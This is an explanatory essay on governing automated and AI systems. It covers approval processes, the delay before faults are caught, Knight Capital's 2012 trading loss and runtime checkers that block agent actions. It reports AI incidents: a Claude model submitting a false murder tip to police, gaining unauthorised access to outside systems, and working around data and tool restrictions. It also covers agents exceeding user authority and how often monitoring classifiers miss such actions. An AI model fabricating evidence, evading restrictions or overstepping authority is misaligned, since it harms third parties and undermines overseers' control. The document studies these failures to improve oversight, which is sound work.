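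Green's survey found that governments rely on human reviewers who can't do the job. He proposes a two-stage process that would require public agencies to get approval before they use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions.

In the first, the agency publishes a written case for using the algorithm. It has to consider whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, which is how many campaigners see predictive policing. If not, the agency considers how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

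| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help if tests show that it improves decisions |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help if tests show that it improves decisions | Only people decide |

For example, a benefits agency might let software calculate a payment from verified income, but have an official decide whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. If people and software will work together, the agency has to test the combination, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who will use the software. It must also plan how to monitor the combination after launch.

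In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the case and can reject it. Green's model for local governments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. The council discusses each department's report at a public meeting before voting. State and federal agencies could instead use "notice and comment", the American procedure for making regulations. The agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains how it responded to them, and courts can check whether it took the comments seriously.

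Green's proposal would change whom people question after a mistake. Green discusses a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false face-recognition match. The officers who relied on the match were closest to the mistake, but the police chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Under the proposal, the chief would have had to defend the system in public before any officer used it.

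The proposal has weaknesses. Councillors may not understand the tests, and a majority may approve a system that mostly harms a minority. Green acknowledges that getting people to participate properly is still difficult. The process would also be slow, which is tolerable for a benefits formula that changes once a year but awkward for an AI agent whose supplier updates it every month. The proposal covers only governments, so no council would vote on the retailer's refund agent. Even so, an agency probably shouldn't use an algorithm to cut people's income if it can't explain publicly why it needs it.

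### From a decision to what the system does

Suppose the retailer's committee learns about the kettle claim and resolves that "the agent must not refuse claims because of ordinary maintenance." A product manager turns this into an instruction for the agent, the developer chooses examples to test it, and the agent interprets what the next customer writes. Somebody has to decide whether descaling a kettle with vinegar counts as ordinary maintenance, and it probably won't be anyone on the committee.

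Oversight bodies mostly make decisions about types of action, which other people and software then have to apply. One of the Oversight Board's first cases shows how long this can take. Instagram's software had removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although the rules allowed nudity in such posts. In January 2021 the board ruled that the removal was wrong and recommended that the company improve the software's ability to read text in images, which engineers then had to work out how to do. In one 30-day period in early 2023, their changes sent about 2,500 posts to human reviewers instead of letting the software remove them.

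An approved system can also change without the committee noticing. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, gives the example of a tool that a company adopts to summarise documents and later uses to rank them. A supplier's update can have a similar effect. In either case the paperwork is still in order, but the committee approved a different use or version of the system. Erpenbach recommends that boards reconsider approval after a major update, a new supplier or a new connection to other software, and regularly ask what the system now does and who relies on it.

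OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a version of this. When the company accepts a model's risks, it records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it also promises to reassess if new uses or connections materially increase the risk. The retailer could do the same by approving the agent only for claims under $500, in English, with the current version of the model. Its software could then send all other claims to a person until the committee had reviewed the approval.

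A defender of committees might reply that their job is to set limits, decide who has to enforce them, and stop the whole system when necessary. A committee that tried to decide 10,000 refunds a day would be doing clerical work at greater expense.

General rules make an oversight committee useful, because one good rule can prevent more harm than a year of careful reviewing. If the committee requires a person to approve any refund above $500, and engineers build that limit into the payment system, the agent can no longer send a mistaken $4,000 refund by itself, even if no one notices the error.

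But the defence assumes that someone carries out the committee's decisions and tells it when they fail. An instruction such as "Treat customers fairly" is too vague for an engineer to implement. The power to halt the agent is also of little use if only the full committee can exercise it. An agent that makes 50 mistakes a day will make about 4,500 between quarterly meetings. The committee would do better to let the supervisor suspend the agent, and then to review her reasons at its next meeting.

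## How long can a system act wrongly before anyone can stop it?

If the supervisor can suspend the refund agent herself, the retailer no longer has to wait up to three months for its committee to meet. But she has no reason to suspend it until she finds out that something is wrong, and by then the agent may have been making the same mistake for weeks.

The **execution-governance gap** is the distance between the moment a system acts and the moment someone with authority can judge and change what it does. Measured in time, it is the sum of four delays: the time people take to detect a problem, to understand it, to decide what to do, and to stop or correct the system. The damage depends on this total and on how often the system does harm:

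harmful acts before correction = rate of harmful acts × (time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay 50 invalid claims a day, averaging $40 each. Customers rarely report refunds they weren't owed, so nobody notices for 20 days, until an accountant sees that refunds are high. An analyst takes three days to find the cause, the committee takes six to agree on a response, and the developer needs one more to install it. Over those 30 days, the agent makes 1,500 wrong refunds, worth $60,000.

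The retailer can save the most by finding the fault sooner. A daily check that revealed it after one day instead of 20 would prevent 950 of the wrong refunds, worth $38,000, while a developer who worked instantly would prevent only 50.

The four steps also don't have to happen in order. If the supervisor is allowed to suspend the agent as soon as she suspects a fault, the analyst can look for the cause while no money is being paid out. But thousands of customers with valid claims then have to wait, perhaps because of a false alarm. Fewer would have to wait if she suspended only the suspicious kind of claim.

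The formula assumes that damage occurs at a steady rate. If a fault spreads, more damage occurs in the last days of a delay than in the first. A hurried repair can also raise the rate.

### 45 minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 the brokerage Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. It used a router called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the markets. On 1 August the router malfunctioned and nearly ruined the company.

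The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a trading function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the router |
| 2005 | Knight moves the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and doesn't test Power Peg again |
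| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code that reuses Power Peg's on-switch. A technician misses one of the eight servers, and nobody checks |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 of these messages before the market opens |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server keeps sending orders for customers whose orders are already complete. Senior staff see a large position building up |
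| The next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activates Power Peg there too |
| About 10:15 a.m. | The router stops sending the orders |

While processing 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction.

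Knight's staff had more trouble tracing the problem than detecting it. The emails arrived up to 89 minutes before the market opened, though Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw the position building when the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

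The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. The final position was more than 3,000 times the limit. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in less than a second.

A person could still have prevented most of the loss by disconnecting the router without first finding the fault. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited the total to roughly $51 million. But Knight had no procedure for halting the router if it malfunctioned. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was trading and made the problem worse.

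Knight had reviewed its controls the year before and decided that they complied with the SEC's rules. Like a weak management audit, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Nobody asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders.

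The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight more than 14 months after the malfunction. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The second case involves a much longer delay and far fewer harmful acts. In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated process in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

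The model filled in the site's tip form. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, and it claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Days since the tip | What happened |
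|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | 0 | The model submits the false tip |
| 28 September | 72 | Anthropic discovers it |
| 7 October | 81 | Anthropic tells the police |
| 8 October | 82 | The company and the police meet |
| 9 October | 83 | Anthropic publishes a report |

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted by ABC News. Whoever wrote them was probably worried about a model deleting data or spending money. A false witness statement does neither, though it could send detectives after an innocent person. The instructions relied on judgement that the model didn't show, since most human testers wouldn't need a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case.

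The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic described the impact of this and similar incidents as minimal, while the police called the delay "unacceptable". Both judgements can be right, because only one false tip is known and the delay therefore added little harm. If the process had sent one every day, about 72 would have gone out before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

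Detection took 72 of the 81 days before the police heard about the tip. The formula excludes the other nine if the model sent nothing more, but they could still have mattered, because detectives who had believed the tip would have spent them following a lead that Anthropic already knew was false.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incidents into four categories. Claude submitted a sensitive form, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency.

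According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that when a model can't finish a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. The false tip fits this description less well, since nothing seems to have been blocking the model.

After finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the process that had produced it and added a validation step to future tests. It also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That prevents the problem in tests, but a customer using an agent to book flights can't cut it off from the web. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the test instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but recognises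 that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. Сизов adds that the company doesn't yet consider its alignment training sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

### Records that nobody has searched

Anthropic took even longer to find a more serious incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

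Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, which dated from January, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months.

The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic reported on 9 September that it had found no other incident of similar or greater severity. It discovered the false tip, which it considers much less serious, 19 days later.

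Keeping a log does little to shorten the delay unless a person or program checks it for the right kind of problem. A search for break-ins, for example, can easily miss a polite message on a public form.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who can work out what happened after the danger has passed. But the classifier probably wouldn't have flagged the false tip, because a test on real web pages is supposed to reach the internet.

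### Rohde's argument from machine speed

In *Delegation Without Living Governance*, Rohde (2026) argues that delays like these are built into how institutions govern. Institutions write rules in advance, engineers build systems to comply, and courts or regulators assign responsibility afterwards. This worked when people could keep up with what they supervised. AI agents can make thousands of decisions faster than any committee could reconstruct them, so Rohde thinks such rules and investigations now fail "structurally", however conscientious the people involved are.

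The argument draws on cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback. The mathematician Norbert Wiener showed that control depends on timely observation and response. When a shower has slow pipes, you keep turning up the heat because the water is still cold, and then it scalds you. Similarly, a retailer that reads about January's overpayments in March could tighten the agent's rules after the developer has already fixed the fault, causing the agent to refuse valid claims.

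Rohde also relies on the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's **law of requisite variety**, interpreting it to mean that a regulator must match the complexity and speed of what it regulates. But Ashby's law is about variety, the number of different situations a regulator can respond to differently. In his simplest model, a regulator with *R* possible responses to *D* different disturbances can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*. With 12 disturbances and three responses, at least four outcomes remain, and some may be bad.

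A supervisor with only "approve" and "stop" buttons can't deal properly with a claim that calls for a replacement kettle, a partial refund or another question to the customer, even if she has all day. Wiener supports Rohde's point about speed, and Ashby supports a separate point about the range of available responses.

Rohde adds that complex systems tend to fail through gradual drift, and that people wrongly look for one decisive moment. Knight fits this pattern. It left old code in place in 2003, broke it in 2005 and reactivated it in 2012, and each step probably looked harmless at the time. Rohde proposes a "Governance Twin", an independent layer that runs alongside an AI system, watches for drift and gives people a way to intervene, but presents it only as a concept and doesn't test it.

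A rule can limit losses from failures its writers didn't foresee, so Rohde goes too far in objecting that a rule written in 2024 can't anticipate what an AI agent will decide in 2026. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, required brokers to have controls that prevent orders from exceeding preset capital limits. The SEC didn't need to know about Power Peg, because a cap on total exposure works whatever the cause of the trading. If Knight had obeyed the rule, which was then almost two years old, it would have lost far less.

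Rohde could answer that an automatic cap is a form of governance during operation, and the paper accepts that rules written in advance remain necessary. Rules seem to fail at machine speed when only a person can apply them, after noticing that something has gone wrong.

### When is slow correction good enough?

Speed alone doesn't make slow correction inadequate. An email program may sort thousands of messages a minute and put some in the wrong folder, and the user can usually move them back tomorrow. Slow correction is good enough when the harmful acts are few, when someone can reverse them, and when money can make up for whatever remains. The cases so far differ widely on these points:

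| Harmful act | How many before correction? | Can anyone reverse it? | Can money make up for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a wrong $40 refund | 1,500 in 30 days | Partly, if customers return the money | Yes; the retailer can absorb the loss |
| Knight's router makes unwanted trades | Over 4 million in 45 minutes | Only by trading again, at a loss | Yes, but the sum threatened the company |
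| An AI model sends the police a false tip | One known | Yes, until somebody acts on it | Not fully, for a person wrongly suspected |
| A program wrongly cuts housing benefit | Depends on how soon officials notice | The payment, yes; an eviction, often not | Only partly |
| A test car kills a pedestrian | One | No | No |

The retailer can tolerate a 30-day delay, but any intervention in the test car must come while there is still time to brake, even if the car rarely makes mistakes.

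Reversing an act also requires knowing whom it affected. If the agent wrongly refuses 1,500 claims, the retailer can pay them all late only if it searches its records for the affected customers. If it waits for them to complain, most will never get their money. Late payment also doesn't undo all the harm. A family whose benefit stops for a month may have to borrow or skip meals, even if the agency later pays the arrears.

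Mistakes also become harder to reverse over time. A customer who receives $4,000 by mistake will probably still have it the next morning, but may have spent it three months later. A long delay therefore increases both the number of harmful acts and the difficulty of reversing each one. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly cuts payments to another 50 people each day for 30 days, then restores them all. If 1% of those 1,500 people have already lost their homes, correcting the program won't reverse those 15 evictions.

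This helps institutions decide where to spend money on stopping a system faster. The retailer can let the agent reject a duplicate claim and wait until next week to review the decision. It should be much more careful about letting the agent report a customer to the police for fraud.

### Gaps in time, information and authority

Stopping a system can take a long time even when it acts slowly enough for people to intervene. Sometimes the people who know what it is doing aren't the ones who can stop it.

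Imagining a system running ten times more slowly helps separate problems of speed, authority and information. Knight's router would have lost about $46 million in its 45 minutes instead of about $460 million, so speed was a large part of the problem. Staff would still have lacked guidance on when to disconnect it, which is a gap in authority. Slowing Claude Haiku 4.5 down would have made no difference, because it needed to send only one message. Anthropic had the authority to shut the process down and did so once it found the tip, but for 72 days it lacked the information to act.

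The Philadelphia police couldn't tell from the form that a machine had written it, and even if they had known, they couldn't have switched off a test on Anthropic's computers. The Robodebt scheme continued after tribunal members objected, which shows that people who see a problem can lack the authority to stop it for years, even when machine speed isn't a factor.

At the retailer, the supervisor may notice that the agent keeps refusing claims that mention descaling, but she can't change the returns policy. The committee can, but its members see only a report that 99.5% of decisions are correct. The supervisor needs a way to put the problem on the committee's agenda, and permission to hold such claims until it decides. Giving the committee more power or the supervisor a faster screen wouldn't help.

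The retailer could grant that permission with one sentence in her job description. Permission would not have been enough at Knight, where the position passed its limit in about a second, too quickly for anyone to react. Only a control that acted before the orders left could have kept the position within its limit.

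## Can rules be enforced while the system is acting?

Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on its account, but nobody had connected the limit to anything that could block an order. In **runtime enforcement**, a separate component checks each action a running system proposes and blocks those that break the rules before they take effect. Cash machines have long done this by checking a customer's balance before paying out.

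AI agents are harder to check than cash machines because they choose their own actions. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that the person writing the rules can't list in advance everything an agent might attempt.

### From proposal to record

Suppose the refund agent has misread a receipt and wants to pay a customer $4,000 for a $40 kettle. With runtime enforcement, the payment goes through these steps:

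1. **Proposal.** The agent asks for the payment. It can't make the payment itself, because it doesn't hold the password to the payment system.
2. **Identity.** The checker establishes which program is asking. It relies on a digital credential that expires within minutes, and ignores whatever the agent claims about itself.
3. **Delegated authority.** The checker looks up on whose behalf the agent is acting and within what limits. The retailer's committee has let it pay up to $500, and hasn't withdrawn that permission.
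4. **Policy.** The checker compares the payment with the retailer's other rules, such as "no refund may exceed the price paid".
5. **Decision.** The checker allows the payment, blocks it, or escalates it to the supervisor.
6. **Record.** The checker writes down what it decided and why.

Escalation is for lawful but consequential actions, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The record should hold the request, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier linking the request to its record, as *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes.

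In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the checker also consults a kill switch on every request. If the supervisor revokes the agent's permission, the agent's next action fails. This is much more reliable than typing "stop" to an agent, which works only if the agent complies.

Instructing an agent to "never refund more than $500" makes a larger refund less likely but doesn't enforce the limit, because nothing stops the agent if it tries to issue one anyway. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends using training and instructions as a first filter and having an independent checker make the final decision.

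Oswal and Cadeddu's checker blocks any action that nobody has defined. If the refund agent tries to issue a gift voucher, the checker blocks it and records the attempt. A manager can then decide whether to write a rule about vouchers.

### The policy function

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a mathematical version of step 4. They treat each policy as a function:

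πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s∗, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

| Symbol | Meaning | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| j | The policy in question | "No refund may exceed the price paid" |
| A | The agent's identity, with registered details such as its owner and purpose | The refund agent |
| Pᵢ | The path, meaning the i steps the agent has taken so far in this task, each with its type, input and output | It has read the customer's message and the receipt |
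| s∗ | The proposed next action, with its type and input (nobody knows its output yet) | Pay $4,000 |
| Σ | Shared facts about all the organisation's agents | Another agent has already sent this customer a new kettle |
| πⱼ | The probability that the action would break policy j | 1, because the kettle cost $40 |

An agent's path, meaning the actions it has already taken, matters because a $40 refund may be right the first time and wrong the second. Ordinary access control only grants or withholds permission to use the payment system, so it allows both refunds or blocks both. Kaptein and colleagues treat access control as a special case in which the rule uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

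The checker combines the results of all the policies into one score, the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

vᵢ = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If one policy returns 0.1 and another 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28. This is a true probability only if the policies are independent. Two policies triggered by the same warning sign count it twice, and a retailer with 100 cautious policies could block nearly everything.

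The organisation then chooses the scores at which the checker lets an action pass, steers it (for example, by pausing for a person's approval) or blocks it. Blocking everything would prevent every violation but make the agent useless. Kaptein and colleagues therefore want an organisation to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations within a **risk budget**, *B*. They add up the final scores of all tasks in progress, and the total must not exceed *B*. If 20 refund claims are in progress and each ends with a score of 0.005, the total is 0.1.

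A policy must always return the same number for the same inputs, so that an auditor can recompute any decision. It therefore cannot query a language model, whose output may differ the next time. Kaptein and colleagues would treat such a query as another step in the agent's path.

A checker can also evaluate actions after they happen, by reading the logs. It can then raise an alarm but can't prevent the actions, so some of the execution-governance gap remains. Checking beforehand eliminates the gap for any action the checker blocks. Kaptein and colleagues prefer checking beforehand, but a retailer that rents its agent from another company may receive only the logs, in which case it can check only afterward.

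The framework states risks more precisely than anyone knows them. Kaptein and colleagues, who are developing a commercial product based on it, report no experiments. Their product treats the scores as ratings of seriousness because nobody has yet compared them with how often violations occur, and until someone does, a budget of 0.1 violations means little. For now, most useful policies are yes-or-no rules, such as a cap on payments.

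### Approvals that expire

Time often passes between an approval and the action it permits. Suppose the supervisor approves a $600 refund for a coffee machine on Monday, and the payment goes out on Tuesday. Overnight, the warehouse opens the returned box and finds it empty. Her approval was reasonable when she gave it, but the retailer shouldn't pay.

The facts can change after a system approves an action but before it carries the action out. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, call this the evaluation-execution gap. In their example, an AI insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the claim now needs senior review.

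The solution separates the **approval**, a decision by a person or an authorised agent, from the **allowance**, the checker's permission to act on that decision now. The checker stores every fact, rule and authority on which the approval depended. If any of them changes, the allowance lapses, and it stays lapsed even if the change is reversed. The checker checks them again immediately before the payment, and no new information can enter between this final check and the payment.

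Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals became invalid after being given. Their system held 14 of the actions in time and had to compensate for one that was already under way. A comparison system caught none of the 15, but only because the researchers had designed it not to recheck approvals. They acknowledge that a simpler system that reran the rules just before payment could catch many of the same changes.

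The extra safety also took more of people's time, because the system sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, while the comparison system sent five. In one case it asked for a new decision because the amount had changed slightly, though it was still within the same limit. Too many of these requests would bring back approval fatigue. Expiring approvals therefore seem most useful for large payments that wait for days, and of little use for a $40 refund that goes out in seconds.

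### Evidence from someone other than the agent

A checker that relies on the agent's reading of a receipt can approve a $4,000 refund just because the agent reported a $4,000 purchase. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes getting the facts from independent sources instead. The idea comes from professions such as medicine, where a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for interactions with other drugs, and a valid licence, though nobody monitors the doctor's thoughts.

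At the retailer, this **precondition attestation** could work as follows:

1. The agent declares that it wants to refund this particular claim. The checker gives the request a unique number and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent asks the card company what the customer paid, and asks the warehouse whether the kettle came back. Each replies with a digitally signed statement that carries the request's number and an expiry time.
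3. The checker verifies the signatures, the number and the expiry times, then applies the retailer's rules to the facts in the statements.
4. If the rules permit the refund, the checker makes the payment or gives the agent a permission that covers only this payment.

The agent can't forge the card company's signature or reuse a statement from another claim. If it misreads the receipt, the card company's figure of $40 still blocks the payment.

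A signature proves who made a statement, but the statement can still be false, for example if a warehouse worker scans the wrong box. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that a fact can change before its statement expires, and that an agent can satisfy every precondition for an action its owner never wanted. His paper presents a proof of concept and doesn't measure how well it works.

Collecting two signed statements for each of 10,000 small refunds would probably cost more than it saved, so the retailer might require them only above $500. The statements also wouldn't have helped the customer who descaled her kettle, because both sources would have confirmed her story, and the agent refused her claim because it misunderstood what she wrote. The manufacturer's manual probably tells people to descale the kettle, but somebody would have had to think of checking it.

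### A classifier in place of the supervisor

It is harder for a program to check whether a person has agreed to something than whether $4,000 is more than $40, because agreement depends on what the person wrote and what they meant. Anthropic uses a language model to check for agreement in Claude Code, where users were accepting 93% of permission requests.

The classifier, which Anthropic calls "auto mode", doesn't check actions that read files or edit them within the user's project. It checks other actions in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, and blocks the action if the answer is unclear. Anything it flags goes to the second stage, which reasons about the action before deciding.

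The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't bias the classifier's decisions. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, a person takes over.

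Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. One contained overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by deleting something in its way.

| Test set | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Overeager action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
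| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Leak missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through.

To illustrate what such rates would mean, suppose the retailer puts a checker with the same error rates in front of its refund agent. Suppose also that all 50 of the agent's daily mistakes are refunds it shouldn't pay:

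- It would miss 17% of the 50 wrong refunds, or about 9.
- It would stop the other 41 or so.
- It would block 0.4% of the 9,950 correct decisions, or about 40.

About half of the 81 blocked refunds would therefore be correct. At two minutes each, the supervisor would review them all in under three hours, whereas checking all 10,000 decisions would take 333 hours. With the first stage alone, the checker would miss only about three wrong refunds, but the supervisor would have nearly 900 cases to review, or 30 hours of work.

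The real results could be quite different. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, or five to 15 missed wrong refunds a day. Anthropic also tested the classifier on coding, where a dangerous command often looks dangerous, while a wrong $40 refund looks much like a correct one.

Anthropic has since improved the classifier, and in August 2026 the company began making it the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but only 5% of those that came after 50 or more other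 requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. In Yan's experiment, people who judged each action separately stopped 60% of the excessive ones, so the size of the classifier's advantage probably depends a lot on who the people are and how many requests they get. Even Anthropic, which sells the product, advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

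### Rules that nobody wrote down

Anthropic looked into why its classifier missed overeager actions. In most of the cases it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed the benefits.

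Often the user never stated the rule. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic checkers in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent should have deleted only the user's own files, but it proposed deleting a colleague's, and the checker approved.

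The three checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that went beyond the user's permission. But 132 of those 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and submitted the same actions again:

| Checker | Excessive actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
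|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures differ slightly from the original ones because the checkers' results vary between runs. Switching to stronger models didn't consistently help. When the agents themselves received the rules at the start, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 attempts.

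The results look more alarming than they are because the tasks came from a benchmark that deliberately leaves requests vague. They also give too much reason for optimism, since Yang and colleagues took the missing rules from the answer key, which a real manager doesn't have. Still, writing down the limits seems to be the easiest improvement available, and both the agent and the checker should get them.

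Even a clear rule doesn't always stop a system from acting without proper authority. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the possible damage was small or reversible. A retailer could have the same problem if its checker let small refunds through without authority. The committee, not the checker, should decide whether that is acceptable.

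No committee can write every rule in advance. Once the retailer's committee has written "descaling is not misuse", runtime enforcement can apply that rule to every later claim, but somebody has to tell the committee about the first claim that shows the rule is needed.

### What the checker can't check

A checker examines only the actions that pass through it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a checker's position determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. If the retailer checks refunds made through its website but not through its phone system, its rules cover only the website. Bhadane and colleagues exclude unregistered actions from their guarantee for this reason.

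A checker could also miss the agent's refusal of the kettle customer's claim. No money moves when the agent refuses a claim, so a checker attached to the payment system has nothing to check. To catch refusals, the retailer would have to treat "refuse a claim" as an action that needs permission.

Even when an action reaches the checker, its description may not reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes temporary files in one project and irreplaceable ones in another, depending on the script it runs. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, shows the effects to a language model, and keeps or discards the result.

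Caper uses a model to judge commands after observing their effects. It was tested on 102 tasks that contained hidden harm, each paired with an identical-looking harmless task. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and Caper blocked 1% of the harmless ones. When the same model judged the commands without observing their effects, harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. But Caper can't try out a bank transfer, because a rollback doesn't bring back money that has left the bank.

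The checker can also break down, so the retailer has to choose between **fail-closed**, which blocks any action the checker hasn't ruled on, and **fail-open**, which allows it. Kaptein and colleagues consider fail-closed the only acceptable default when regulation requires a guarantee. Oswal and Cadeddu agree that it's right for a security control, but warn that any outage of the checker then stops every agent it governs. Customers can wait an hour for a refund, but a self-driving car can't just do nothing at 60 mph, so its designers need a safe fallback, such as pulling over.

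Some breakdowns are hard to notice. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, applied one policy at four checkpoints in a system he had built. Their decisions matched in every comparison he could make, except that one checkpoint skipped the policy for a rare kind of input. Depending on the settings, the action then either failed without a proper record or wasn't stopped. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that one of their components, meant to verify records, verified nothing for 50 days while its status showed as ready. The retailer could catch such a failure by sending its checker a fake $4,000 refund every morning and confirming that it blocks the payment.

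A high blocking rate can also be misleading. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether checkers could tell when the same action, such as a refund, was authorised and when it wasn't. When a small model had to answer in one particular format, it failed to give a usable decision in at least 117 of 160 cases. Each failure blocked the action, so the model seemed very safe even though it had judged fewer than a third of the cases.

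A second checker is not always worth having. In another test, which used 1,215 requests, one model approved a single request it should have refused. When a second model also had to agree, the pair avoided that mistake but rejected 171 valid requests.

### Who answers for a miss?

Suppose the retailer's checker misses nine wrong refunds today. To its customers and regulators, the retailer is responsible for what its agent does, whatever checker it uses. Who should answer for the misses within the retailer, or between the retailer and its suppliers, depends on why they happened:

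| Why the wrong refund went out | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| No rule covered it, or the rule was wrong | The rule's author, here the retailer's committee |
| The rule was clear, but the checker misapplied it more often than its maker had stated | The checker's maker |
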